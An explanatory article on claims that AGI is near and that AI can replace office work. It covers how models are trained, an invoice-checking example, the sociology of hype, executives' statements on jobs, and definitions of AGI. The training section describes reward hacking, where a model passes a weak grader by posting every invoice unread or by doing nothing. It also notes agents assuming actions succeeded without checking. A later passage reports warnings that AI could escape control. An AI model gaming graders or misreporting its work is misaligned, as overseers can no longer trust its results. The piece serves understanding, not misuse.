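# Claims that AGI is near and that AI models can replace most human work

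## The claim and how the models behind it are trained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Leaders of AI companies, investors and some researchers hold that AGI is close or already here, and that models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude can take over most paid work. One plain statement of this view is willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on how AI companies should gather training data. In it, willdepue expects two existing training methods, with the right data for each, to be "generally sufficient" for most economically valuable tasks. The forecast assumes a little more progress in algorithms and continued growth in computing power, and it puts physical work about three years behind office work.

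Statements like this tend to combine three claims: that AGI is near, that AI can replace most human work, and that such replacement requires only training on rich enough data. Any of them can be true while the others are false. willdepue regards today's systems as far from much of what people expected of AGI, and compares the economy to chess, where engines won without general intelligence. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, argued similarly in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Douglas said that the algorithms of the time could automate white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stopped, provided companies had enough of the right data. Bricken expected that to happen within five years, even with models that lack general intelligence.

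One claim can also be true when another is false. Someone who expects AGI soon from a new algorithm that needs little data would accept the first claim and reject the third. Many people could also keep their jobs after AGI arrives, because the law requires a person or customers insist on one.

### Tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are small units of text, image, sound or action. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* gives the example of a five-word sentence about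 a flugelhorn player that becomes nine tokens, four of them for "flugelhorn". Inside the model each token is a number, and a line of computer code becomes a string of numbers just as a line of prose does.

A model can also click a mouse by writing text. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want Claude to operate a desktop computer, represents a click as the command "left_click" and a pair of screen coordinates, such as 512 and 742. The model writes these as tokens, and a separate program reads them and moves the pointer.

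Robots need one more step, because movements are continuous and tokens are discrete. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, showed one way to convert between them with Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They gave pieces of text the numbers below 32,000. They sorted continuous values, such as the torque on a robot's joint, into 1,024 bins and gave each bin a number from 32,000 upwards. When Gato produced one of those numbers as an action, software converted it back into a command for the robot, and the resulting camera images and joint readings were added to the sequence as tokens. *RT-2* (2023), a robot-control model from Google DeepMind, combined this idea with a model already trained on text and images from the web, and represented robot actions as text tokens.

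OpenVLA, a later robot model, uses seven tokens for each movement: three for the shift of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* that models with this simple design have only a limited ability to apply their skills in new situations. Many newer robot models therefore keep the language model to understand instructions and add a separate module to produce the movement. Emitting everything as tokens works for a robot, but it suits office software better.

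### Teaching a model to check an invoice

When a supplier sends a company an invoice for 40 chairs, someone has to check that the company ordered 40 chairs at that price, that 40 arrived and that the tax is right, then enter the invoice in the ledger and pay it. A model learns to do this in stages.

**Pretraining** comes first. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point the model has to predict the next token. The measure of its error, called the loss, is

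$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

where $s_1$ to $s_L$ are the tokens of a passage and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. Say that the passage is an invoice with a net price of 1,000 and tax at 20%, and that the next token is "200". A model that gave "200" a probability of 1% incurs a loss of about 4.6 at that point. At 90% the loss is about 0.1. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. As Bricken explained to Patel, the training signal here is very dense, since every single token supplies some.

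After pretraining, the model knows a good deal about invoices, including what tax is and why firms compare bills with orders, but it has no particular tendency to check an invoice it is given. Asked to continue the document, it may well produce a second invoice. Developers often then train the model further on more specialised material, which here might include accounting manuals. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls this mid-training and notes that it uses the same algorithm and objective as pretraining.

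**Training on human demonstrations** teaches a model to carry out a task step by step. For example, software might record each step an experienced clerk takes to process an invoice: opening the bill, finding the purchase order, comparing a quantity, typing a note. This record is called a trajectory. The model again learns by predicting the next token, but developers can restrict the loss to the tokens they want it to learn to produce. Reed and colleagues did this with Gato, which learned to predict text and actions but not the images it received from its surroundings. In the invoice example, the model would learn to predict the clerk's actions but not what the screen would show. One good trajectory is enough to train on, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI. The method also suits work that is easy to demonstrate but hard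 to grade automatically.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, nobody has to demonstrate the steps. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This requires an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or problem that includes tasks, an automatic grader and a way for the model to act. For office work, the environment may be a copy of a spreadsheet program or of a company's accounting system.

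*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with an invoice task of this kind, which has the same parts as a training task. The model receives six supplier invoices with the matching purchase orders and records of goods received. It has to list every discrepancy, post to the ledger only the invoices that match in full, and submit a report. The grader checks whether the ledger contains exactly the right invoices and whether the list of discrepancies is complete and correct, however persuasive the model's closing message is. Ten of the 15 models passed when they had the right information from the start.

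For RL, a developer would have the model try the six invoices many times. Suppose three of 64 attempts succeed. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group average, so the three successes score far above it and the 61 failures slightly below. Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in those three attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For this reason, Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. RL relies on pretraining to make the model competent enough to succeed occasionally. Even then, RL gives a sparser signal than pretraining, because a long series of searches and comparisons may produce only one score.

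What the model learns then depends on the grader. If the grader counted only the valid invoices that reached the ledger, a model could earn full marks by posting all six without reading them. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain found that people in the industry cite resistance to it as the main mark of a good environment. Checking only for forbidden actions is also inadequate, because a model can pass by doing nothing. One model in Zhu and colleagues' results had a perfect record on the rules against forbidden actions but completed none of the tasks.

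RL with automatic grading began with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the major new training stage of 2025. Its use for office work has since grown. *Skill2Env* (2026) presents a method for generating environments from written descriptions of skills. In one of its examples, which resembles that of the 40 chairs, the model must check a supplier's quarterly billing against the contract, the travel receipts, the tax rules and the ledger of payments. Mechanize, one of the firms that specialise in building such environments, sells them to the leading AI companies. It concentrates for now on software engineering, but its stated long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the ...".

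### Use as an agent

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes out an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. In Anthropic's setup for desktop use, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action or when the loop reaches a limit the developer set. To process the invoice for the chairs, the agent would open it, search for the order, read the delivery record and post the entry.

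A model also has to notice when that information changes. Zhu and colleagues ran their invoice task a second time with an outdated delivery record, and sent a correction when the model first opened it. Six of the ten models that had passed the original task failed this version. In another version, the ledger returned only "submitted" after the first posting, and the model had to check whether the entry had gone through. These were small models that fit on a personal computer, and each had one run per version, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The weakness does appear in larger models, though. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and advises developers to instruct it to take a screenshot after each step. Developers can also require a person to approve consequential actions, such as payments.

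Chatbots in 2023 mostly answered questions in a text box, but in December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous mathematical problems that had stood open for decades. In *November Inflection*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2026) recalls writing his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades in the trade; AI has written his code since. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the company's agents now produce more than three days of research output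 for each human day.

### Tasks, jobs and replacement

A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can check, such as matching six invoices. A job is a changing set of tasks, together with responsibility for the whole. The clerk who matches invoices also calls the supplier whose bank details have suddenly changed, works out what to do about a delivery that nobody signed for, and explains to an auditor why a payment went out months earlier. According to willdepue, automating a full job requires training data that covers its whole range of tasks, tools and unusual cases, as well as the long chains of work that connect them.

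Tests usually measure tasks, and they often exclude final responsibility for the work. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction finance. Two of its tasks, assigning invoices to the correct accounts and withholding payments when a contractor's insurance papers are not in order, were among the hardest for all three models tested. The instructions also forbade the agents to move money, so even an agent with a perfect score would have left the last step of the invoice example to someone else.

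Replacement differs from assistance. If an agent checks 500 invoices overnight and a clerk spends the morning on the 20 it flagged, the agent is assisting the clerk, who finishes the work faster. The company may then need fewer clerks, unless the number of invoices grows. Replacement means that work a person used to be paid to do is now done without a paid person. In this example, the agent would check and pay the invoices, and nobody on the payroll would review the result.

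## What hype is and how claims about AGI and jobs spread

Hype is promotion that promises more, or sooner, than the evidence offered for it supports. For example, a company that sells an AI agent for checking invoices might report that the agent correctly handled 98% of 10,000 real invoices in a test, and later find that it fails on a new customer's handwritten delivery notes. That would be an honest error, because the claim matched what the company knew. A prediction that the agent will reach 99.9% within two years would be a bold forecast if the company explained which trend it was extending and what could break that trend. The company would be engaging in hype if it showed the agent handling six tidy invoices and announced that accounts departments would be gone by next year. It would be committing fraud if it told investors that software did the work while clerks secretly checked the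 invoices.

Hype differs from fraud because the speaker doesn't have to know that the statement is false. Many people who overstate what a technology can do believe what they say. A hyped claim can also come true. Accounts departments might close next year, but six tidy invoices would still have been poor evidence for predicting it. A researcher writing for 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, uses a wider definition that includes collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion. That definition describes a whole episode of excitement, while the narrower one makes it possible to judge a single claim.

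Four questions help with that judgement:

- Does the claim define its terms, so that a listener knows whether "half of jobs" means jobs that disappear or jobs that change?
- Does it carry a date?
- Does the speaker offer evidence for the size and date of the prediction, and not only evidence that AI is improving?
- If the prediction fails, does the speaker admit it and revise it?

The same questions apply to a sceptic who says AI will never do an accountant's work. A claim that fails all four may still be right, but nobody has much reason to act on it.

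### Expectations, deep hype and criti-hype

Sociologists have studied technological promises for more than twenty years. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that many scientific ventures depend on expectations for momentum, especially before a product has shown practical value and while investors have to keep paying. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) describe expectations as present representations of what a technology will be able to do later. A central idea in this field is that expectations are performative, meaning they help bring about what they describe. In *The Future as Practice*, Alvial-Palavicino (2015) adds that a predicted future creates urgency whether people present it as an opportunity or a threat.

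An exaggerated prediction about AI can become partly true a few years later because people act on it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, defended the industry's predictions in June 2026 in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder. He argued that each tenfold increase in computing power has brought a steady gain on tests, and that more increases will bring more gains. Investors who believe this pay for more computing power, and the models then improve. Investment can only have this effect where money can buy what the models lack, and for many jobs that is an open question.

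In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises that can't be checked at any point. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints, while deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time and can hold attention and investment for much longer. AGI suits deep hype because it is unsettled what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money, and each of these gaps gives promoters room to adjust the story. The makers of a new insulin have far less room because it is easier to tell when a narrowly defined product has failed. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI both as something after which the world goes on much as before and as something whose effect on science may surpass everything else.

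The concept fits promises of limitless abundance well, but it fits a forecast about office work within 18 months poorly, because that forecast can be checked when the 18 months are over. The paper is also theoretical, interpreting selected statements by prominent people without measuring how much those statements influenced investment. A word's vagueness is not evidence about what machines can do. Sceptics can make uncheckable claims too. Newport, a computer scientist and author, has called superintelligence a fairy tale, and a claim that something will never happen has no date by which it can be checked.

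Critics can also spread the claims they attack. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this criti-hype, which he defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Vice applied the idea, from Vinsel's essay *You're Doing it Wrong*, to talk of AI doom. Suppose the invoice company says that its agent will replace every accountant, and a critic warns the public that it will. The critic disapproves, but has accepted the company's claim without testing it.

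### From a vague term to a funding round

Claims about AGI tend to spread in steps, usually starting with the term itself. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) collects some of its meanings. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had no concise definition. People can therefore agree that AGI is important while meaning quite different things by it.

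Predicted dates give people a reason to hurry. By early 2025 Altman had written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves says this creates a sense that a window is about to close. But AGI is a vague term, so when the predicted year arrives, the speaker and the critics can each pick the definition that makes them right.

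Next, a company demonstrates its model. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, AI firms presented ChatGPT as proof that large, unexpected advances would come soon. When a model writes working software in front of an audience, that is real evidence that it can write that software. The audience exaggerates when it extends the result to law or accounting, often with the company's encouragement. Decoder's host pressed Suleyman on this, saying that a computer shows at once whether code runs, while a judge who receives a bad legal filing may punish the lawyer. Suleyman replied that good code also takes judgement, and that chatbots had become good at conversation without any automatic check. His main measure of success was his own impression of one task, that his AI assistant's daily briefing is better than what his chief of staff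 can produce.

The press then carries the claim to people who never saw the demonstration. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles on AI that six British news outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources in the articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study covers one country and predates ChatGPT, so its percentages may not describe 2026, but it shows that companies already shaped much of the coverage before the current boom.

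Stories also build on one another. Fortune (2026) reported a forecast by Suleyman in February 2026 and noted that it echoed that week's viral essay by the AI researcher Matt Shumer. Fortune had also published a version of that essay. A reader who read both could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

Investors are an important audience for these claims. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) observes that forecasts of AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and power supplies. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest round ever for a private technology start-up. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), explains why replacing workers is an attractive promise. In his version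 of the pitch, a boss dismisses a worker, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. On a salary of $60,000, the AI company would receive $30,000 a year, while an ordinary chatbot subscription brings in a few hundred dollars. A company that promised only to help the same worker would find it harder to charge that much.

Finally, people cite the investment as proof of the claim that attracted it. Doctorow argues that ordinary savers are putting money into AI because large institutions already have. People can cite job cuts as proof in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which carried Amodei's warning about office jobs, listed layoffs at Microsoft and other companies among the signs that the change was under way. A year later, in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief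 AI officer, gave another explanation. She said that AI is expensive, that layoffs help pay for it, and that AI has become a convenient reason for any staff cuts. If she is right, a company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres can look as if it has replaced those workers with AI.

Heavy investment is still some evidence for these claims, because it shows that people with money at risk, some of them well informed, expect a return. But many of these investors are watching each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

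### Who gains from the claims

AI labs have the most to gain from a belief that AGI is near. It helps them recruit researchers, get a hearing from governments, and raise the vast sums they need for chips and electricity before most of the revenue exists. Chip makers sell to the labs, so when they forecast continued growth in AI, they are also forecasting their own orders. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have both made declarations about AGI's arrival. Sellers of training data benefit from the narrower belief that data is the main thing still missing. Mechanize, for instance, would sell fewer RL environments if progress depended on an algorithm that needed few examples.

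Executives in other industries can use talk of replacement to present a cost problem as a technology strategy. Such talk also puts pressure on their staff. Axios disclosed in its 2025 article that before the company approves a new post, its managers have to explain why AI will not be doing the job.

Claims about AGI and jobs give journalists a story that takes little work to report and is hard to refute the same day. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses what he calls "CEO said a thing!" media of repeating doomsday claims while AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Jones (2026) similarly complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that when AI researchers give probabilities of human extinction in interviews, reporters repeat them without asking for evidence. Forecasters gain readers and influence by predicting striking dates, although those who publish probabilities also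 create a record that others can score.

Opponents also have interests. Safety campaigners want members, donations and new laws, and frightening forecasts help them get all three. Jones's article appears on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign that asks readers to donate and join a march. Professional sceptics sell books, talks and subscriptions, and a book that says the evidence is mixed is harder to sell than one that takes a side. Hanna and Bender's article ends with a reading list that includes their own book, *The AI Con*.

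Financial interests do not fully explain what people believe about AGI. In a survey of AI researchers cited in Barfield's report, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, while company leaders sounded far more confident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that this is because people who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to join the companies that use them. In that case, they held the belief before they had a financial interest in it.

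### Four statements about office jobs

Between May 2025 and June 2026, three of the AI industry's best-known executives made a series of statements about office work, and the press reported the later ones as a retreat from the earlier ones.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article gives no calculation behind the estimate that half of those jobs could go. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the week before, and he had spent that day on stage promoting what it could do. When Axios asked him about the charge of hype, he answered that sceptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and acknowledged that this was not in his own economic interest.

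In a video interview with the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Suleyman said he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer. Tom's Hardware transcribed the forecast in *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job*. According to TechSpot, he also spoke in the interview of "professional-grade AGI" and the large share of the business market that Microsoft expected it to win, so his prediction also described a product the company hoped to sell.

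The newspaper's own post about the interview, which TechSpot reproduces, kept the word "tasks", but other outlets did not. The headline in Tom's Hardware turned the forecast into the replacement of every white-collar job, and Fortune gave law and business graduates 18 months until they were "out of luck". In May, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), mocked the business press for rerunning the three-month-old prediction, but it also repeated the exaggeration by saying that Suleyman had given "our jobs" 12 to 18 months.

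On 26 May 2026 Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then (Reuters, via TechCentral). He said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, and that he was delighted to be wrong about the jobs. He gave no employment figures. He based his explanation partly on his own experience of letting an AI answer his messages, then going back to writing some himself because people care about dealing with a person. He added that the danger he had warned of might still arrive. In February, Fortune (2026) had reported that he expected more displacement.

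Suleyman discussed the forecast again on Decoder on 8 June. The host read his February words back to him and concluded that lawyers and accountants would have no jobs within a year. Suleyman correctly objected that he had said "tasks", and that a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. But his February forecast covered most of what those professionals do at a computer, and he did not say in the quoted passage that the jobs would remain. When asked whether opposition had changed how he spoke, he said his views had not changed in six months. He also said that more and more "work, tasks, jobs, roles" would eventually be automated, whether that took a few years or twenty.

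In 2026, Amodei first softened his warnings about job losses and then renewed them. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him in early May as changing his story. He had begun to refer to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get about ten times as much done. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a month later he said lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. It also reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and expected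 none on unemployment over the next year. Despite Amodei's later remarks, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) counts him among the executives who had reversed themselves. It also says he had predicted the loss of all white-collar jobs, when he had said half of the entry-level ones.

The four questions from the start of this section give different results for each speaker:

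| Speaker | Defined? | Dated? | Evidence offered | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Partly: half of entry-level office jobs, unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Rapid progress of the models | Softened in May 2026, hardened in June |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Partly: "most" tasks, with no measure of "fully automated" | February to August 2027 | Past gains from computing power | Clarified in June 2026; says his view is the same |
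| Altman, on his earlier expectation | No: "more impact" on entry-level jobs | No: "by now" | None in the report | Yes, in May 2026 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Mostly: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Labour statistics and records of how people use Claude | Not yet due |

### Learning from evidence or managing public anger

The simplest explanation for the executives' softer tone is that they learned something. Altman said that a specific expectation had not been met and offered a reason. The evidence available to him supported this. Axios reported that same week that, according to Stanford researchers, US unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI.

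The other explanation is that AI had become unpopular and the companies needed to calm people down. Decoder's host told Suleyman that graduating students had booed speakers who praised AI and that some places had banned data centres. The host said the industry had promised to replace everyone's job, met political resistance and changed its tone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had recently said the industry needed "social permission". OpenAI had another reason to reassure people, since it was reportedly weeks away from filing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. The softer message was not consistent even within Microsoft. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* notes that Nadella had just suggested companies treat AI agents like employees.

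Public anger explains Suleyman's change of emphasis better than new evidence does. Events could not yet have refuted him, because his deadline was still at least eight months away, and he denied having changed his mind. Altman's admission looks more like learning, partly because he left open the possibility that he would still turn out to be right. The admission's timing was convenient, but that doesn't show it was dishonest.

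The explanation about anger fits Anthropic less well. In the week of Altman's speech, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, and Amodei's gloomier statements followed in June. A cynic could answer that both companies were marketing themselves, OpenAI as reassuring and Anthropic as serious. That might be true, but because this explanation fits both reassurance and alarm, neither can be used to test it. A better test would be whether the executives publish new figures with new dates, as McCrory came close to doing.

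### Whether talk of AGI serves power

Some critics care more about what the predictions allow companies and governments to do than about whether they are accurate. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A goal so large and vague takes priority over every other goal, and its future benefits are used to excuse the harm it does now. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that AGI offers the best chance of solving climate change. The institute argues that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, while AGI's promoters say only that it will change everything. The money goes to the few companies that already control the data and computing power.

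Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate both the Stargate data-centre project, announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up.

This is good advice for a case like Schmidt's. He gives no date or mechanism, and he asks the public to make a sacrifice now. The critics can be right about who profits from a claim, but they are less reliable about what the technology can do. In 2025, Hanna and Bender wrote that ChatGPT is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, and the AI Now Institute repeated the view that models can only remix what people have already made. Since then, models trained to predict the next token have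 solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

Warnings of catastrophe have drawn the same suspicion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI was quite likely to escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Fortune (2026), the warning reached over 100 million accounts on X, and the senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz responded to it. Politicians gave far less attention to a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, when he left Google in May 2023.

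Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin that month, treats such warnings as a sales pitch. As he describes the pitch, a machine that could destroy humanity must be immensely powerful and therefore worth an immense investment, and the danger becomes a reason for careful people to build it before careless ones do. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He thinks the doomsday argument mistakes a convenient way of describing the model's behaviour for a real cause of it.

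Others have also described AI companies' warnings as a sales pitch. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observed that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then raise tens of billions of dollars. Serazio (2026) made the argument again in October in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. In 2025, Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, parodied the attitude for Barfield: the technology is so dangerous that only I can operate it, so you will have to depend on me.

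A financial motive does not make a claim false. A roofer who says that a roof leaks will earn money from the repair, but the way to check is to inspect the roof. The New Republic describes a company issuing a warning and then raising money, which would look the same whether the warning was true, mistaken or cynical. Investors may also be paying for products that sell well. Seymour's thermostat comparison does not rule out harm either. A thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without wanting anything, and an AI agent that reliably steers towards a bad result can do harm whether or not that result counts as its goal.

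Some people who warn about AI also have no AI product to sell. Barfield names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, among the researchers who see serious dangers. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), takes the risks seriously and concludes that society should reduce the AI industry's power, which someone selling AI would be unlikely to propose. Jacobin published it eight days before Seymour's essay. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises the wider habit on the political left of mocking AI instead of studying it. Even Jones, who calls the talk of extinction criti-hype, considers an AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure a serious risk.

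Jones is right to demand evidence from people who announce a 10% chance of extinction, but he overstates his case when he writes that there is no evidence at all that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI had announced its automated research intern a month before his article appeared. That is still a long way from a machine that improves itself without human help, and further still from one that could cause extinction. Hubinger's estimate has a number and a date, but ten years without a catastrophe would not show that a 10% risk had been wrong. Judging the estimate before then requires examining the reasoning behind it.

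## What AGI means and whether it has arrived

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's launch posts listed test results and did not use the term "AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

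People who accepted these declarations and people who rejected them were mostly looking at the same test results, but they disagreed about what results would show that AGI had arrived.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts.

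In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels for rating AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and whether their abilities are narrow or general. A chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Emerging AGI, the lowest general level, only has to match or slightly beat an unskilled person. Competent AGI has to reach the median of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the higher thresholds as the 90th percentile of skilled adults for Expert, the 99th for Virtuoso, and better than every human for Superhuman. The tasks have to matter in the real world and include learning new skills, but the system doesn't need consciousness or a body. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees and propose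 five levels of it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. This definition compares AI with a person instead of with the economy. An AI meets this standard by scoring 100% on a set of tasks adapted from human intelligence tests.

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. People often credit Huang with defining AGI by this test, but Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman proposed the definition and that few AI researchers accept it.

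The fifth standard is a bet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, published it in December 2024 as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They listed ten tasks:

- Four are for ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
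- Two are for experts: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a client who is not a programmer.
- Four are for the most able people: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count.

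The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on human intelligence tests or on how efficiently a system learns, and it was undecided under economic definitions because nobody had shown that AI was substituting for workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so others might sort them differently.

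### How the score out of 100 works

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each one 10 points, and divide those points among narrower abilities. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out unstated rules from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on this ability, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on working out unstated rules. The AGI score is the sum over all ten abilities.

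| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition behind these numbers lists tasks, such as recalling yesterday's conversation, but sets no fixed exam. A person judges whether the AI can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders can reach different totals.

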